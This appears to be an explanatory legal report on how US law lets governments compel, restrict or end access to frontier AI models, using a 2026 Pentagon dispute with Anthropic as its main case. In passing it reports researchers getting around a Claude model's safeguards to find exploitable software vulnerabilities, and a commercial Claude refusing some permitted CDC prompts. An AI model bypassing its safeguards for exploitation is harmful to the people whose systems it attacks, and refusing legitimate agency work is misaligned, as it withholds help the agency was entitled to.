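# Legal powers governments can use to compel or end access to AI models

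## How do governments get access to AI models, and who can cut it off?

Private companies make almost all frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and governments rent or license them much as other customers do. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War in 2026 government documents) opened an unclassified AI platform named GenAI.mil in December 2025. More than 1.3 million department personnel used it within five months, according to the department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

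A government that relies on a private supplier for AI models may lose access to them, or may later want to stop using them. US law gives officials tools for both situations. It is unsettled whether these powers, taken together, are more likely to keep models available to security agencies (the military, intelligence and homeland-security bodies that use them) or to remove models over safety concerns. The answer depends partly on who has technical control of a model. An order to stop using a model works only if someone is able to shut it off, and a developer cannot carry out a threat to withdraw a model it cannot access.

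### Who holds the switch

Access to a model means being able to run it, which doesn't require having its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). An agency can get access in four main ways, which differ in who could turn the model off.

The simplest way for a government to get access to an AI model is a contract with the developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that runs the model as its own service can cut off access by ending that service. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it took down two new Claude models for all users after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, the Associated Press reported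 in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it has kept some of this control even in classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs, including classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses) that it can update. If the description is right, OpenAI can probably block particular uses while the contract runs. It is less clear whether OpenAI could shut off the whole service immediately, since it mentions only a right to terminate the contract if the government violates it.

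An agency can also rent a model from a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, and it runs them in accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS therefore controls access, and under the terms in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the applicable policies or fails to answer its inquiries. A developer that wanted to cut off one Bedrock customer would presumably have to work through AWS. These are commercial terms, and a classified contract may well differ.

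An integrator, which sells software with other firms' models inside it, adds another company to the supply chain. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, sells such software to the military. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform with a security level up to "secret". Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model inside classified systems. An agency using such a product may have no contract with the developer, and the integrator can remove or replace the model. In 2026, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

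For security agencies, the most important case is a copy of the model on a classified network. Senior Pentagon officials and Anthropic have disagreed about whether the vendor can still reach such a copy. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a court filing that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Ramasamy said that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic cannot see military users' prompts or patch the model in place. To change the model, he said, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before the Pentagon approves it for use.

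The government produced no evidence to the contrary and dropped the argument, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the point as undisputed. This is stronger evidence than a company's assurance usually is, because the government had every reason to contest it. But it covers only Anthropic's deployments, where the power to shut off the model lay with the Pentagon and the companies that hosted it. Anthropic could still withhold the next version, which would leave an agency running an aging copy.

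In practice the four routes overlap. Claude reached the Pentagon as a copy on classified networks, hosted by a cloud provider and used inside an integrator's product. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) places it inside Palantir's Maven toolkit. The article also reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies on May 1, 2026, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which hold secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Michael said that the new suppliers included open-source ones. An agency that holds its own copy of a model with openly published weights needs no outside permission to keep running it.

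It is hard to say who could shut off the other companies' models. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She also asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms.

An agency can always stop using a model, however it got access. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, announced that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks.

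### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Developers often want a say in what customers do with a model. They can write usage restrictions into the contract or train the model to refuse. People call both "guardrails", but they differ greatly in practice.

Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work is an example of a contractual restriction. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The government version, Claude Gov, contained a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the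 monitor could not intervene. If an officer had broken the rules, Anthropic would have had to learn of it some other way and then rely on its rights under the contract.

When a restriction is trained into a model, the model itself refuses requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts without anyone at Anthropic having to notice a breach or invoke a contract clause. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Training may not have been the only cause of the refusals, since commercial Claude also has filters that can intervene during use, and the court's account of the incident does not separate their effect from that of training.

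A signature is enough to remove a contractual limit on a model's use, but removing a trained refusal may require a different version of the model, and usually the developer's help. This difference matters for the "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include this clause. It overrides the developer's policy contractually but does not by itself change the model's training.

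OpenAI's agreement mixes the approaches. The company accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, added wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and says it will not supply models without their safety training. Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, objects that OpenAI's only way to make the government comply is its freedom to walk away. That seems right about the contract's wording, but less obviously right about the classifiers, which would work without anyone going to court if they function as OpenAI describes.

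### Three legal tools

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Its priorities power lets the government require a company to accept a defense order and perform it ahead of other work. Its allocations power lets the government control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

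Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract when the contractor has done nothing wrong, in return for a limited payment. It applies to one contract at a time. An agency that gets a model only through an integrator has no contract with the developer to end and must deal with the integrator instead.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. The Pentagon can make this finding for national-security systems under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), and a 2018 law gave agency heads generally a similar power under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 ("Section 4713"). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its last two usage restrictions, and Anthropic sued.

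| Tool | Who invokes it | Whom it binds | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president, or a department to which the president has delegated the power | The developer, and any other supplier that receives a priority order | Chiefly compels it; could perhaps do either, because the allocations power governs distribution |
| Termination for convenience | The agency's contracting officer | The company that holds the contract and, through it, the subcontractors | Ends it |
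| Supply-chain-risk designation | The secretary of defense (Section 3252) or an agency head (Section 4713) | The agency's own buyers, and contractors in their work on the systems the order covers | Ends it |

The last column gives the legal effect, but a government can threaten to use a power in order to achieve the opposite. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" within three days or face a designation, and raised the DPA as an alternative. The designation would have ended the Pentagon's use of Claude, but Hegseth threatened it to get Claude on broader terms.

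### Four reasons for removing a model

Officials might want to end access to a model on safety grounds, because they worry it may cause harm through malfunction, misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or misuse. The Commerce Department's restriction of June 2026 is an example. According to Anthropic, as reported by the Associated Press, the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one model, Claude Fable 5, and could then use it to find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them.

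A customer may be satisfied with how a model performs and still object to the conditions attached to it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Foreign ownership raises a separate concern about who controls the supplier. Duffy names the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and the Russian firm Kaspersky as the sort of threat Congress had in mind when it wrote the supply-chain statutes. Before the Anthropic dispute, the government had publicly used the 2018 law only once, in 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

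Data security is about where an agency's information goes. AWS, for instance, keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock for up to 30 days to detect abuse, though it makes exceptions for some customers. Its staff may review anything that classifiers flag. An agency could find this unacceptable even if the model worked perfectly and its developer were American.

The Anthropic dispute shows how easily these reasons can be confused. Anthropic defended its restrictions partly on safety grounds, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon removed Claude because it wanted fewer limits on the model's use, not because it shared that doubt. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

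The law also treats the reasons differently. Termination for convenience requires no fault by the contractor, so an agency could use it for any of the four reasons. Section 3252 is much narrower because it defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. A foreign-controlled supplier may easily fit that definition, but a model from a well-meaning American company that malfunctions does not obviously fit it, even if the malfunction is dangerous. A record of exclusions aimed at Russian or Chinese suppliers is therefore weak evidence of what an agency would do about an unsafe model that it had come to depend on.

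## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI developer to do?

Public reports of Hegseth's February 2026 threat against Anthropic did not make clear exactly what a DPA order would have required, and its legality would depend heavily on that. The government can almost certainly use the Act to get priority over other customers for a model that a developer already sells. Lawyers disagree about whether it can use the Act to remove the developer's usage restrictions. The legal case for forcing a developer to retrain its model is weaker still. All of these demands would rest on Title I of the Act, which contains the priorities and allocations powers.

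### What Title I allows

The central provision is 50 U.S.C. § 4511, *Priority in contracts and orders*. Under the priorities power, the president may require any person "capable of their performance" to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other contracts. The allocations power lets the president distribute goods, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the national defense seems to call for. The powers to require priority and acceptance do not cover employment contracts.

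The threshold for using these powers is low because the president need only judge that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has also widened the definition of national defense over the years to include homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool of economic intervention.

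Section 4511(b) bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for any use of Title I. That seems too broad, since the text requires it only for control of the civilian market. An order requiring one developer to serve one agency would probably not need the finding.

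Presidents have delegated these powers to federal departments. A 2012 executive order assigns food, energy, health, civil transportation and water to separate departments, and most other goods and services to the Commerce Department. Commerce would ordinarily handle orders for an AI model, and it lets the Pentagon and other agencies place orders under its rules.

### How a rated order works

The rules are in Title 15, part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A rated order is rated either DO or DX. All DO orders rank equally and take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. The DX rating is for programs of the highest national urgency and needs the defense secretary's explicit approval, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) Fact Sheet* (2026).

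A valid order has four elements: the rating and a symbol for the program it supports, a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is for national defense use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. If any element is missing, the supplier must treat the order as an ordinary one.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For some emergency orders, the deadline can be as short as six hours. If the supplier cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but a conflict with unrated work is not a valid reason to reject the date.

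Section 700.13(c) of the regulation lets a supplier refuse an order on five other grounds, as long as it does not discriminate among customers. The section does not mention AI models, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| A supplier may refuse if... | A possible AI case |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment | An agency rejects a usage policy that every other customer accepts |
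| It does not supply the item or perform the service | An agency wants a version of a model that the developer has never offered |
| It makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | An agency wants an unreleased model that only the developer's staff use |
| The buyer, other than the US government, makes the item itself | A contractor orders computing capacity of a kind it already provides |
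| Filling the order would break another order or rule under the Act or related statutes | Commerce has already directed the same capacity elsewhere |

All five grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Commerce could therefore later take away a developer's valid ground for refusing, although the developer could still argue in court that the statute did not allow Commerce to go so far.

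Willful violation carries criminal and civil penalties, including a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Congress set the maximum fine in 1950. In November 2024 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates use of the Act across the government, proposed raising it to $100,000 because the existing maximum probably no longer deterred anyone. Either fine would be negligible for a company with a $200 million Pentagon contract. The risk of prosecution would probably worry its executives more. The government can also ask a court to enforce an order.

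The Act also bars ordinary customers from recovering damages when a company delays their work because of a rated order. A developer therefore can't refuse a rated order on the grounds that other customers might sue.

### How often the government uses these powers

Priority ratings are routine. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by Congress's audit office, lists more than 2.5 million of them in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. The Pentagon placed about 84 percent, or 2.1 million. That figure is a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts it awarded, because its documentation describes every procurement contract as rated.

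| Agency | Estimated priority ratings, fiscal years 2018–2024 |
|---|---|
| Defense | 2.1 million |
| Energy | 412,204 |
| Homeland Security | 1,536 |
| Health and Human Services | 82 |
| Commerce | 13 |

Nearly all rated orders were for military goods, but not all were for hardware. FEMA placed hundreds of rated orders in 2019, some of them for information technology, according to FEMA's *The Defense Production Act Committee*. The totals are a poor measure of compulsion, because many suppliers would have delivered on time anyway. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies cannot see whether a company had to move other customers' orders to fill a rated one.

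Allocation orders are much rarer. GAO found only one in the same seven years, a 2020 order on scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government used it to make two US companies sell imported face masks to the Department of Health and Human Services. FEMA officials called this an anomaly because earlier allocation orders had covered raw materials, not finished products.

The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes three kinds of allocation order that Commerce can issue. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires it to take or refrain from particular actions, and an allotment limits how much of something may go to a specified use. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a recipient must comply and may not charge more because of the order. Each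 order must describe the required action in detail and give start and end dates.

As of February 2026, the Commerce Department had not issued an allocation order for more than a decade. It issued one that August, after President Trump found that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to national defense. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order required US sellers of shredded lithium-ion battery material and tungsten scrap to sell all of it to buyers in the United States for a year from August 27, unless Commerce granted an exception. The government is therefore using its allocations power, but battery scrap is very different from a hosted AI model. The order limited who could buy a material and didn't require anyone to make a different one.

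### An example: computing capacity to run a model

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 AI chips that can run a certain model. It has promised 7,000 to commercial customers and 2,000 to the Pentagon under an earlier DO order, and 1,000 are idle. The Pentagon now wants 3,000 more from June 1 to run a model it already has a license to use. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the regulation.

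1. **The order arrives.** It carries the rating DO-A7, in which A7 is the symbol for defense electronics and communications equipment. (This assumes that the Pentagon counts the work under that program.) It also has the June 1 date, a signature and the required statement.

2. **The provider decides whether it must accept.** It already rents out this kind of capacity and can free enough by June 1, so it has no ground for refusing. If the order came in on a Monday, the provider must answer by the Monday three weeks later, barring public holidays.

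3. **The provider looks for the chips.** The 1,000 idle ones go first. The new order may not interfere with the earlier DO order, so the other 2,000 have to come from commercial customers. Chips that cannot run the model are unaffected.

4. **A commercial customer loses its place.** Say the provider chooses a drug company that had reserved 2,000 chips for June. The drug company signed its contract first, but that doesn't help it, because a rated order binds the supplier even at the expense of existing unrated orders. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) puts the same duty on suppliers that receive its ratings.

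5. **The provider bills the Pentagon.** It may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order, but it can pass on extra costs of meeting the date. The drug company cannot recover damages from the provider for the delay and may have to look for capacity elsewhere.

6. **The rating moves down the supply chain.** If the provider has to rent some of the capacity from another US data-center company, it must put the same DO-A7 rating on that order. (It may leave the rating off an order below a threshold of at least $125,000 if it can get timely delivery without one.) It could not use the rating to buy chips for a general expansion without special permission.

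With a DX rating, the provider would have only 10 working days to answer. It would also have to displace the earlier DO order if it could not meet both delivery dates.

The order in this example secures chips but not a model. An agency could run an open-weight model on them without anyone's permission, but it would still need the developer's license to run a proprietary one and would have to follow any restrictions in it.

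### Earlier service

The mildest demand the government could make of a developer is to be served first. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, treats this power as well established and notes that agencies already use it for software and IT services. His example in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) is priority access to Anthropic's programming interface, which would give the government the same product as other customers, but sooner.

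A developer couldn't refuse a rated order just because it had never worked with the military. Companies must accept rated orders from new customers too, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), an FAQ from the Commerce Department office that runs the system. The developer's best objections would be that the agency had ordered more capacity than it needed or wanted it sooner than necessary, both of which the regulation forbids. It could also refuse an order for a model it had never released.

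But priority alone would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the Pentagon already had Claude and the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use it. The regulation forbids a supplier from imposing worse terms on a rated order than on a comparable unrated one, but it does not entitle the government to better terms. A developer with a standard usage policy could therefore serve the Pentagon first and leave the policy in place.

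### The same model without contractual restrictions

Rozenshtein thought the government was most likely demanding that Anthropic stop forbidding certain uses of Claude. The government would have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms, since Claude's weights and capabilities would not change. A federal court later found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, which would help this argument because Anthropic's engineers would have had nothing to build.

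The government could place a rated order and have Commerce override the company's right to insist on its regular terms. It could instead issue an allocation order and rely on the words "upon such conditions", which, read literally, let the president set the terms on which a company provides a service.

Anthropic could have replied that usage restrictions are part of the service it sells. On this view, Claude without them is a product Anthropic doesn't offer to anyone, and Title I does not clearly let the government demand a product that doesn't exist. The regulation partly supports this argument because it lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Anthropic had adapted its policy for Pentagon work, which makes the terms look less regular, but Rozenshtein notes that it had kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance since it entered the defense market.

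The company could also argue from the purposes of the priority and allocation powers. Section 4511 lets the president require a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to move orders up the queue but not to rewrite them. Allocation is usually a remedy for shortage, and GAO describes it as a tool for when priority ratings cannot draw enough supply from the market. The Pentagon was not short of copies of Claude. The government would answer, fairly, that § 4511(a) contains no general shortage requirement.

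A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept an executive claim to vast power. Rozenshtein writes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would probably help a developer less than it helped the importers, because the DPA exists to let presidents compel private companies to act. But it is unclear whether Congress meant to let presidents set the terms on which a company licenses its technology.

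Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein, who quotes him, thinks the breadth of the allocations language arguably favors the government. That seems right for an allocation order. The government's case for an ordinary rated order looks weaker, because the regulation's default rule favors the company and Commerce would have to step in to change it.

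### A retrained model

The government could go further and order a developer to train a new version of its model without certain refusals, since new contract terms would not remove limits that are trained into the model.

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that the Act can make companies supply things they do not normally make. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, doubts this because so large a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law" and is not.

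The agencies do have a textual argument. Section 4511 refers to anyone "capable" of performing a contract, not only to companies that already sell the item. A developer that trained a model to refuse is presumably capable of training one that doesn't. Rozenshtein adds that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology, which the government could say covers retraining.

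Commerce's own guidance supports the opposite view. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that under its regulation it "cannot compel a company to produce an item that it does not supply". It was answering a question about a supplier that had changed a raw material's specification and no longer wanted to make the old version. The bureau would not say in general whether the two versions were the same item, because that depended on the inputs and the manufacturing process. A dispute over a retrained model would raise a similar problem, with the government calling it a variant of an existing product and the developer pointing to the new training needed to produce it.

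The developer's past business could matter a good deal. Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov and had helped make Claude usable for the CDC. A company that customizes models for agencies will find it harder to say that retraining is "a service not performed", though it could still argue that it had never sold the particular change the government wanted.

The closest precedents come from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York denied the request, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In the better-known case, over a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, the government withdrew its request after unlocking the phone without Apple's help, so no appeals court settled the issue.

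Those cases only partly help an AI developer. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. The DPA directly authorizes the government to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger position. Still, the New York ruling suggests that a judge may hesitate to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its product, at least where Congress has not clearly authorized it.

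Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If a developer's choices about how its model responds are editorial judgment, an order to reverse them might compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could argue that it was buying a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake the output on a classified network for Anthropic's opinion. This argument seems fairly strong for a model that only officials see, but it does not fully answer the objection to making the company's staff do the training.

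The Defense Production Act's priority and acceptance powers do not cover contracts of employment, so an order could bind the company without stopping its researchers from resigning. Steel mills could usually replace workers who left, but a developer might struggle to replace the few people who know how to retrain a frontier model well. A court would also find it hard to tell whether a disappointing result came from defiance or from the difficulty of the work.

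Forced retraining looks like the weakest of the three demands. The government has a plausible reading of the word "capable", but it would have to overcome Commerce's guidance, courts' suspicion of broad claims based on unclear text, and an unsettled constitutional objection.

### Could the government simply take the model?

Title I does not authorize officials to seize a model's weights and run the model themselves, even if the developer refuses every order. The 1950 Act originally allowed the government to take equipment and supplies from private owners, but GAO notes that Congress had let that power expire by 1953.

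The Supreme Court set the outer limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on the president's general constitutional powers instead of the seizure procedures Congress had provided, which the government considered too slow. The Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Robert Jackson's influential concurrence said that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with what Congress has decided.

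A president who seized a model under the DPA today would be claiming a power that Congress once gave and then allowed to lapse, which is a weak position under Jackson's reasoning. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But those orders must be for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, and a general-purpose AI model does not obviously qualify.

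*Youngstown* is less help to a developer that receives an order to sell, because Truman acted without a statute, while a rated order is issued under one. The developer would have to show that the order exceeded the statute, which again depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

### The threat and the record so far

No Title I order compelling an AI developer to supply a model has become public. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 account of recent DPA use covers medical supplies, munitions, minerals and energy. It mentions no such order, but its list is not exhaustive. In 2023, the Biden administration used a different part of the Act, Title VII, to make AI developers report information about their models.

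Some AI developers may already hold rated orders, if the Pentagon's practice of rating all its procurement contracts extends to its agreements for AI services. An ordinary rating would give the Pentagon priority in delivery, but it would not show that anyone had forced the companies to sell or to change their terms.

Bullock suggested that a developer that received a coercive order would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. The company would have good reason to comply in the meantime, since willfully violating the order is a crime.

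The government may also get a result without issuing an order. Baker points out that simply having the power may be enough to get one through consultation. In Rozenshtein's view, Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat of using the DPA was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. It wasn't enough in this case, and the Pentagon turned to a supply-chain-risk designation instead. That made the DPA argument harder to sustain, because it is hard to argue that the government must have a company's model for national defense while also declaring the company a risk to national defense.

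### When the Act expires

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, and they lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress extended them to September 30, 2026. They have reportedly been extended again to December, though that date is less certain. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure keeps a separate law on sharing cyber-threat information in force until December 11, which would fit the reported extension of the Act. A rated order placed after a lapse would face an obvious legal challenge.

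The main renewal bill is the DPA Modernization Act, *H.R. 7688* (2026), which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026. It would extend the expiring powers to September 2031, but would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents can declare national emergencies fairly easily, so this limit might not stop a determined administration. But the government would at least have to explain which emergency an order to an AI developer was meant to address, and a disagreement over contract terms would be hard to present as one.

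The bill deals with AI only indirectly. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to assess how AI and other technologies affect national defense supply chains, according to Legis1, a legislative-information service. The published summaries describe no provision that would settle whether the government can override a developer's usage restrictions or order it to retrain a model.

House members have also tried to renew the Act through the annual defense bill. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio offered the whole Modernization Act as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Representative French Hill of Arkansas offered a much shorter amendment to the same print (2026), which would extend the Act to 2031 without changing Title I. Under Hill's amendment, a future defense secretary could make the same threat to an AI developer, and it would be just as unclear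 whether the threat would hold up in court.

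## How can an agency end its contract for a model, and what does that achieve?

An agency needs far less legal authority to stop buying a model than to force a developer to supply one. It can end almost any procurement contract whenever it decides that this is in the government's interest, a power called termination for convenience. It then usually owes only for work already done and the cost of stopping. Each termination ends only one contract. When officials tried to remove Claude from the whole government in early 2026, most of them seem to have blocked access to it instead of terminating contracts.

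### The standard clauses

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, contains several termination clauses. The standard one for larger fixed-price contracts is clause 52.249-2, *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). Under this clause, the contracting officer, who signs and manages the contract for the agency, may end all or part of the work after determining that this is "in the Government's interest". The officer must send the contractor a notice with the extent of the termination and its effective date.

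The contractor then stops the work covered by the notice, ends the related subcontracts and submits a settlement proposal. The government pays the contract price for anything it has accepted. For unfinished work, it pays the contractor's costs, a fair profit on the work done, and reasonable closing costs such as settlements with subcontractors. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected to make on the rest of the contract.

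Smaller fixed-price contracts use a much shorter clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price) (Short Form)* (1984). It requires written notice and leaves payment details to Part 49 of the regulation.

Neither clause would normally govern a subscription to an AI model. Agencies must buy commercial products and services where these meet their needs, and commercial contracts have their own terms. The FAR Council, made up of the agencies that jointly maintain the FAR, sets out those terms in its rewritten commercial rules, *Part 12* (2025). Clause 52.212-4(l) lets the government end a contract for its "sole convenience". The contractor must then immediately stop all work and make its suppliers and subcontractors stop too.

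| Clause | Typical use | What the contractor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 52.249-2 | Larger fixed-price contracts | Price of accepted items, costs of unfinished work, a fair profit on that work and closing costs |
| 52.249-1 | Smaller fixed-price contracts | Payment under Part 49 |
| 52.212-4(l) | Commercial products and services | A share of the price equal to the share of work done, plus reasonable charges caused by the termination |

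A termination under the commercial clause is simpler to settle. The contractor can prove its charges with its ordinary business records, and the clause gives the government no right to audit them. But the contractor can't recover costs it could reasonably have avoided.

These clause numbers have so far stayed the same in a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that began in 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA) told its staff that the new Part 49 kept all the existing clauses with their text unchanged. The instructions for ending commercial contracts moved from section 12.403 to section 12.304, and their content changed. Under the old text, officers were to terminate only when this would be in the government's best interests, and they could use Part 49 as guidance. The new section omits the best-interests condition and bars officers from using Part 49's procedures.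 Agencies have already issued contracts on the new terms, according to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, a guide from the law firm Wiley.

In June 2026 the FAR Council's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Parts 3 and 49* (2026) proposed cutting the time for submitting a settlement proposal under the standard clause, 52.249-2, from one year to 90 days. The council is also considering renumbering every clause, so 52.249-2 might begin with 52.4 instead. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reported that the final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026.

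An agency that hasn't decided whether to end a contract may be able to issue a stop-work order, which typically pauses the work for up to 90 days. The agency must then either let the work resume or terminate the contract.

The standard commercial terms give the developer no matching right to end the contract. It must keep performing while a dispute under the contract is resolved. If it stops, the agency can terminate for cause, pay nothing for services the agency has not accepted, and seek damages. A developer that came to believe its model was unsafe for an agency's work therefore could not leave unless it had negotiated a right to do so. The rules allow the parties to negotiate such a right because the termination paragraphs are among those they may adapt to customary commercial practice.

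### How courts limit the power

A contractor that challenges a termination for convenience in court usually loses. The main exception dates from *Torncello v. United States* (1982). The Navy had hired a company to maintain housing near San Diego, including pest control, but gave the pest-control work to a cheaper supplier it had known about before awarding the contract. The Navy later argued that the termination clause allowed this. The Court of Claims disagreed, reasoning that the Navy would have promised nothing if it could escape the contract at will because of facts it had known from the start. The lead opinion would have allowed termination only if circumstances had changed since the contract was signed.

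The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most federal contract cases, narrowed *Torncello* in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Krygoski to demolish an abandoned military site in Michigan. The site turned out to contain far more asbestos than the Corps had estimated, so the Corps ended the contract and asked for new bids. The Federal Circuit upheld the termination and read *Torncello* as applying only when an agency never intended to keep its promise. Other contractors must show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion to challenge a termination successfully.

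Bad faith is hard to prove because courts presume that officials act in good faith. They generally require clear and convincing evidence to the contrary, such as proof that an official specifically intended to injure the contractor. A contractor that proves bad faith can treat the termination as a breach of contract and claim its lost profits.

These limits would rarely protect an AI developer. An agency has an ordinary business reason to end a contract if it wants a model with fewer usage restrictions or has discovered a dangerous malfunction. Because the agency doesn't have to prove that the model is unsafe, termination for convenience is a fairly good tool for acting on early or incomplete evidence of harm.

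The First Amendment imposes a separate limit. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its board, unless the county's interests as a customer outweighed his right to speak. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not give a yes-or-no answer, and the court replied that precedent had already ruled this out.

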